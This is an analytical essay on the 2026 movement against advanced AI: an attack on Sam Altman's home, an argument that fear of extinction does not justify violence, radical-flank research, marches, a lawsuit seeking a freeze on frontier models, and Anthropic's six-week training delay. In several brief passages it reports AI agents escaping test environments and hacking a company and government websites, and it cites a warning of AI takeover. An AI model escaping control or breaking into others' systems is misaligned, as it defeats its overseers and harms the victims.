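At 4:12 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police detained Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, about an hour later (Dawn, *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). He had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

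Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard he had come to warn someone that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened the children of its staff. In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026).

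The suspect in the Altman attack had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said he had posted 34 messages in two years, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages after the attack, as the group does for anyone it bans, but had stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told that it would.

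The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI" (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether fear of extinction justifies violence

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that telling young, anxious people that extinction is imminent will drive some of them to extremes.

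The argument behind this may convince some frightened people. Most people think force is permissible against someone who is about to kill innocent people, if nothing else will stop them. If AI developers are about to kill everyone, the same principle seems to permit force against them. On this view, anyone who believes in the danger but rejects violence is either insincere or a coward. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a similar gap between how urgent the movement says the danger is and how willing it is to take drastic measures.

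The argument fails even for someone who is certain of the danger. Force in defence of others is justified only if it is likely to prevent the harm, and an attack on one executive would not stop AGI, because the company would appoint another and its competitors would carry on. An attack would also make a treaty or a law less likely, because politicians don't want to appear to give in to terrorists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack delays AGI by two weeks, and that a full year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by two percentage points. The delay then lowers the risk by about 0.08 points. But if a treaty would lower the risk by 20 points, and the attack makes a treaty one percentage point less likely, that raises the risk by 0.2 points. Besides harming its victims, the attack would raise the risk of extinction by about 0.12 points overall.

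Many members of the campaign against abortion in the United States, for example, believe that clinics kill innocent people every day, yet almost none of them have used violence. A few did, and when one of them murdered a doctor in Florida in 1993, Congress responded by making it a federal crime to block a clinic's entrance, which brought harsher punishment for peaceful blockades too.

But a strategic argument against violence is not enough on its own, because someone who is sure that no treaty will ever pass may decide they have nothing to lose. Stop AI's proposal has this weakness. It rejects violence mainly because "violence will not work", then says civil disobedience may not work either but is worth trying "if we are all going to die". A reader could apply the same reasoning to violence. PauseAI says that everyone deserves to be safe, Altman included, which is a safer reason because it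 doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. The rule against violence also makes sense because people have been sincerely certain of many catastrophes that never came, and a society in which each of them could kill because of a private prediction would be extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2023 between lawful force and violence by individuals.

PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible for most members, but the Altman case is poor evidence for it, because the suspect had found both communities and both had told him that violence was unacceptable.

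One difficulty with Weiss-Blatt's charge is that campaigners are not the only people who talk about extinction. Altman signed the 2023 statement too. If the danger is real, people have to be able to discuss it, even though one listener in several million may react terribly. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against blaming violence on the mere existence of these groups and thinks that ignoring people's concerns feeds resentment. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) add that companies make people desperate by presenting AI as inevitable.

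Groups can, however, choose how they speak about individuals. Calling a named person a murderer, as Stop AI's protester did, suggests that somebody ought to stop that person, whereas saying that a technology might kill everyone is a claim others can dispute. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman and quickly parted ways with him after learning that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. That was the right decision, and other groups would lose little by adopting the same standard.

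### What a radical wing does for moderates

A more respectable argument for groups like Stop AI is that they help PauseAI and ControlAI by making them look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call a movement's extreme wing its radical flank, and it can raise or lower support for the moderates.

The most encouraging experiments were published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg. They had 2,772 people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and varied only the description of a second, more radical group. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, the moderate group looked less extreme by comparison and people supported it more. A radical agenda with ordinary tactics had no such effect.

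Evidence from a real protest suggests the same. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 for several days. Markus Ostarek of Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, and his colleagues had 1,415 people in Britain surveyed before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to grow among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The increase is small, and there was no comparison group that had missed the news. A UN climate summit that opened the same week may have contributed.

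Radical tactics usually reduce support for the groups that use them. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters blocked roads or damaged property. In five of the six, people also became less supportive of the cause. In an American survey from 2022, 46% said disruptive climate protests made them less supportive of action on climate change, and 13% said more. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but they don't suggest that blockades are popular.

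Violence looks worse in the historical record than in the experiments. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%. He also estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% in 1968, using rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to separate the effect of riots from other causes. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns against governments from 1900 to 2006. They found that an armed group fighting for the same cause did not make a campaign more successful, and that fewer people tended to join campaigns that had one.

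These results apply only partly to AI, because the helpful effect depends on people being able to tell the two wings apart. Simpson and colleagues described both groups to their participants, and most people in Britain had known of Friends of the Earth for decades. Few Americans have heard of either PauseAI or Stop AI, and the names are easy to confuse. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters did not treat PauseAI as the reasonable alternative. Elmore, who was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, had to spend part of the week explaining that the suspect had nothing to do with her group.

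A blockade might help ControlAI's lobbyists a little, because politicians who have already met them can more easily compare them with the blockaders. But the studies measured support for organisations and parties, and a few points more support for a moderate group is much less than a vote for a ban. Just Stop Oil also had to stop traffic on one of Britain's busiest roads to produce an increase of 2.6 points, so chaining a door on a Saturday probably had no measurable effect on public opinion.

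## 2026: a wider coalition, a lawsuit and the companies' own delays

Stop AI never had many members, but in 2026 organisations with millions of members began to oppose advanced AI. They included trade unions, religious groups, climate campaigners and child-safety groups, and most had reasons other than the risk of extinction. In November some of them sued five of the largest American developers. The same month Anthropic postponed training its next model, and people have begun to argue over who deserves credit for the delay.

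### Unions, believers and YouTubers

In March, 42 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped to organise. They ranged from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the Progressive Democrats of America, and included the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They want superintelligence prohibited until the conditions in the institute's 2025 statement are met. They also want AI companies to be liable for harm, to stop exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and to face limits on monopoly. A union that mainly cares about jobs can sign for one item and tolerate the others. Combining these demands is a good way to gain many supporters, but the endorsements don't show how many of them would fight for the prohibition.

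In the autumn, Team Human, a group of video creators with more than 300 million subscribers, asked people to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track AI chips, that the United States, China and other major countries slow down together, and that an international watchdog check on them. PauseAI and MIRI have proposed much the same in longer documents that few people have read.

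The subscriber figure overstates the campaign's reach, because many people follow several of these channels, and following a channel is not the same as signing a statement. The engineer Mark Rober's channel alone has 83 million subscribers, more than a quarter of the total. Still, one signature for every thousand subscribers would give Team Human 300,000 names, more than ControlAI's whole mailing list.

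The creators have different worries. The creator of Joseph's Machines signed because AI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Only the first worry is close to the one that led MIRI to draft a treaty.

### The walkout of 20 October

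Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable in August to push for federal laws on AI. On 20 October it held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. On the danger of AI, it mostly quotes people inside AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Irreplaceable's own complaints are about stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance.

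Rallies took place across 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If that turnout was typical, about 1,200 people took part nationally. Some cities probably drew more, but this is a very small number for a coalition that includes a large nurses' union. Many of the partner organisations seem to have lent their names to the coalition without getting their members to attend.

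Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the one for a nuclear freeze, which drew about a million people to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. That campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected one, and President Reagan kept building weapons. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The freeze movement, which was perhaps a thousand times larger than this one, probably helped to make arms control popular but never won a freeze.

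### Two marches in London

On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI's British branch marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a treaty that would pause the training of the most advanced models. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts the turnout at nearly 1,000 people, most of them young.

The organiser had estimated earlier in the year that attendance was doubling every seven months. It grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, doubling about every five months, or faster if one counts only PauseAI's half of the February crowd. But two marches are too few to establish a trend, and the second followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other people's computers.

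Two weeks later, on 5 December, another crowd walked the same route. Pull the Plug had marched with PauseAI in February, but this time its partner was Extinction Rebellion, the climate group known for civil disobedience. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports hundreds of marchers, giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and greater democratic oversight, and complains about copyright theft, misinformation, invasions of privacy and environmental damage. It invited people to march in blocs, such as climate and trade union blocs. The organisers did not ask for a pause or offer a bloc for people who fear extinction, but some people with that fear evidently came, as one placard read "Stop AI before it stops us".

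### What the partners could agree to accept

People with all these motives can call for a slowdown together, but they would find it harder to agree on when to stop campaigning, because a government could satisfy some of them without doing anything about superintelligence.

| Concession | Who might be satisfied | Effect on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Safer chatbots for children | Child-safety and family groups | Almost none |
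| Payment for artists whose work trains models | Actors, writers and musicians | Small, through higher costs |
| Job protection and retraining | Unions | Small, unless it makes AI much less profitable |
| Limits on new data centres | Climate groups and people who live nearby | A real delay, if companies can't build elsewhere |
| A halt to training more capable models | PauseAI | A direct delay |

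The first row would cost AI companies the least, so a politician who wanted to break up the coalition would probably start there. Conversely, a freeze on more capable models would leave today's models in use, and those are already good enough to replace some workers. A translator who joined the walkout could still lose their job even if Irreplaceable won.

The alliance makes the most sense on data centres, since people who object to their water use and people who fear superintelligence would both benefit from having fewer of them. ControlAI's refusal to back limits on data centres seems too strict for a group that wants delay, although a moratorium in one country could move construction to another.

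These allies are still worth having for groups like PauseAI. Their concerns are the ones candidates campaigned on in the midterms, and politicians listen to unions. But PauseAI's reason for the demand is the least popular one, even though the demand itself is popular, and PauseAI can't count on its allies to hold out for a treaty.

### The lawsuit of 12 November

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking for a freeze. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. The last three had endorsed the March declaration.

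According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits ask a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

In September Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted something milder than the Sanders–Casar bill. His organisation is now suing to stop five developers immediately, without waiting for China. He may have changed his mind after another two months of incidents, or he may see the suit as a way to get the companies to negotiate.

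### How the plaintiffs use California law

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The plaintiff doesn't have to be a competitor, and many suits concern things like misleading prices. A violation of almost any other law can make a practice "unlawful". The court can order a company to stop the practice or return money it took, but can't award damages.

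Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The claim about the fourth practice looks the easiest to support, because breaking into a computer is already a crime in California, though the companies can reply that they never intended the break-ins. No law forbids developing AGI, so for the second practice the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that it is unfair or that it violates a more general law.

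They rely partly on the law of public nuisance, which forbids harm to a whole community's health or its use of property. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) says the plaintiffs cite past incidents, in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites, as well as possible future harm. California courts have applied nuisance law to a product before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, because their businesses had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million.

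That case helps to explain why the plaintiffs quote executives so much. In 2015 Altman said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. These remarks are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is a nuisance, because both men were talking about the future of AI in general. Superintelligence has also not yet killed anyone, whereas lead paint had already poisoned children before the first lawsuits over it.

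### The obstacles

The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the plaintiffs argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument may well succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024 from medical groups that opposed an abortion pill, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

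A judge may also think this is a job for legislators. California courts can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complicated policy or supervise an industry day to day. An appeals court did so in 2007 in a case about nursing home staffing, although state law had already set a minimum number of nursing hours per patient. Nobody has set a minimum for AI safety, and a judge who granted this freeze would have to decide what "more capable" means. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at conversation, the parties could argue for months about whether it was more capable.

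The companies will probably also invoke freedom of speech, since courts have treated computer code as protected speech. They can add that a single state judge should not decide how fast the American industry moves. An order against five companies would also leave all other companies, including Chinese ones, free to continue.

Delay makes the first request harder to grant. If the case takes two years to reach judgment, the companies will have released several new generations of models by then. An order that went back to November 2026 would require them to withdraw products that many people had come to depend on, and few judges would want to sign it. A preliminary order could come much sooner, but the plaintiffs would have to show that they were likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order.

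The request about autonomous research is more modest but might matter more. If METR is right about how much AI contributes to Anthropic's research, a judge who limited that contribution could slow the company without taking any product off the market. However, the word "autonomously" leaves the same loophole as ControlAI's British bill, because a company could pay somebody to approve each step.

By 13 November no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so a motion to throw the case out, which would be its first test, was unlikely before mid-December.

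### Sued for speeding up and for slowing down

The nonprofits were not the first to ask a court to intervene.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Defendants | What they object to or want |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI | Misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety; since September, also no new models without outside oversight |
| 18 September | Four paying subscribers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX's AI division | An illegal agreement to slow down |
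| October | Eight states | OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users; no self-improving models unless they share human values |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Those four companies and Meta | A freeze on more capable models |

The states have some advantages over the nonprofits. They enforce their own consumer laws, and their requests are conditional, so a judge could grant them without ending the industry. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

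On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers suing the companies say this was a conspiracy between competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

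The legal worry is serious. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers' society had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider safety as a defence. This suit may fail, because four executives who post approving messages have not necessarily made an agreement. A detailed pact on when to train and what to release would be much riskier. Amodei had seen the problem, and wrote that the government should mediate such talks or "at least enable" them.

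So the companies can lawfully slow down one at a time, which each says it can't risk, or together if a government allows it. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The government's main response so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. In it, the government asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but sets no mandatory timetable and no penalties.

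### Six weeks

Anthropic had long argued that it could compete and be careful at the same time. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that events over the previous few months had convinced him this approach was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes one prominent dissenter, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

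On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had then, and it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

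Anthropic also made a smaller promise, which it calls an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. A reader of StanislavKrym's post thought people were overlooking another sacrifice, which was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei also wants laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles, which include outside evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as employees, and a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, puts the legal waiting period at 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is doing less than a quarter of what the law would require. Parekh also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's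 shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't think the company had given up much.

### Two or three days

In its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

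Both can be right, because Amodei was measuring the delay's harm to Anthropic and the forecasters were measuring its benefit to the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies would reach a dangerous capability in weeks 50, 51 and 54. If the first one loses six weeks, it falls to last place, but the world gains only one week because another company still gets there in week 51. Even that overstates the gain if the first company continues other research in the meantime. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and could use whatever it had learned when it started the postponed run.

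The 14-day wait may do more. Gould and Bostock ran it through the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI research speeds up:

| Wait after each new frontier model | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new generation has to wait again. But Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, even the legal version of the rule would add about a third of a year.

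These numbers come from a model whose assumptions about AI research nobody can check yet, and the two estimates are for different milestones. They still suggest that the trivial-sounding part of the announcement mattered more than what made headlines.

The six-week delay looks even smaller beside METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, instead of postponing one stage of it, and then worked at the doubled speed for another six, it would have made about as much progress in those twelve weeks as it used to make in twelve weeks without stopping.

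OpenAI also slowed down for a time, telling Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The pause came after Florida asked the court to restrain the company, but also around the time when, as Fortune reported, its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and it was pausing for a second time. Florida's request and the escape gave OpenAI two good reasons to stop in the same month, and either could have been enough.

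### The critics' answer

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, corrected the 50 to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from real danger, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

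Amodei still considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because he thinks careful people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

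Some people who helped build modern AI have gone further than Amodei. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in November that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If he is right about the timing, a month gained by waiting periods would help but would be far too short.

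### Who gets the credit

A defender of Anthropic can say that the delay shows the company serving its purpose. Its founders argued that careful people had to be at the frontier, and those people have now postponed a training run, which PauseAI can't do because it doesn't train models. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the heads of three rival developers agreed within a day, whereas Yudkowsky had been asking for more than three years without such success. Amodei (2026) makes the underlying argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how dangerous AI is depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, so it matters who the builders are.

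Campaigners say Anthropic could slow down only because outsiders had changed what was normal. By September 2026 AI agents had embarrassed several companies, a senator had proposed prison sentences for building superintelligence, and well over a thousand industry employees had asked for a way to slow down. A chief executive who called for restraint in 2023 might have frightened investors, but when one did so in November 2026 the share price rose.

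The order of events rules out some versions of this second story. Amodei's September essay came before the walkout, the nonprofits' lawsuit and both London marches, so none of them caused it. The lawsuit came in the month pretraining was due to begin, probably too late to have influenced the decision. The employees' statement, the Sanders–Casar plan and the summer's incidents came early enough to have had an influence, though the companies caused those incidents themselves and campaigners only publicised them.

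The employees are hard to assign to either side. They could put pressure on Anthropic because they worked there or at one of its competitors, which supports the case for working inside. But they asked the government to act because they didn't think any company could slow down alone, and Amodei has said much the same by asking for legislation. If they are right, a company's care in building AGI can't achieve much until outsiders get a law passed.

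Anthropic's internal records would be the most direct evidence of why it decided on the delay. They would show when it made that decision and whether the people who made it had been reading alignment tests and security reviews or memos about Congress and the courts. If the November lawsuit survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand these records, which might settle the question even if the suit never produces a freeze.

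January will be an earlier test of Anthropic's restraint. If the company has not reached its higher standard by then and waits longer, visibly to its own disadvantage and when nobody is protesting, that would be good evidence of restraint from within. If it starts on schedule regardless of the test results, the schedule probably mattered more than the standard. At present outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, because they would need to know what the standard is and have somebody independent check whether Anthropic met it. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants the law to require could do this, and Anthropic could admit them now without a law.

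Comparing companies would also help. The nonprofits sued all five developers, and all five face the same bill. If Meta and Google continue at full speed under that pressure while Anthropic holds back, something about Anthropic matters. If they all slow down once a law or court order looks likely, pressure is the better explanation, and it would have worked on less careful developers too.

For now, Anthropic's explanation of the six weeks is the most believable one. A company that expects its next model to be unusually valuable and unusually dangerous has good reason to secure its computers first, and no evidence has emerged that campaigners forced it to do so. But this does not vindicate the decision to build, which would require Anthropic to have removed more danger than it added, including the danger it added by speeding up the arrival of AGI. Nobody knows how much sooner AGI will arrive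 because Anthropic exists. If it is even one month sooner, a delay of two or three days has offset at most a tenth of that.
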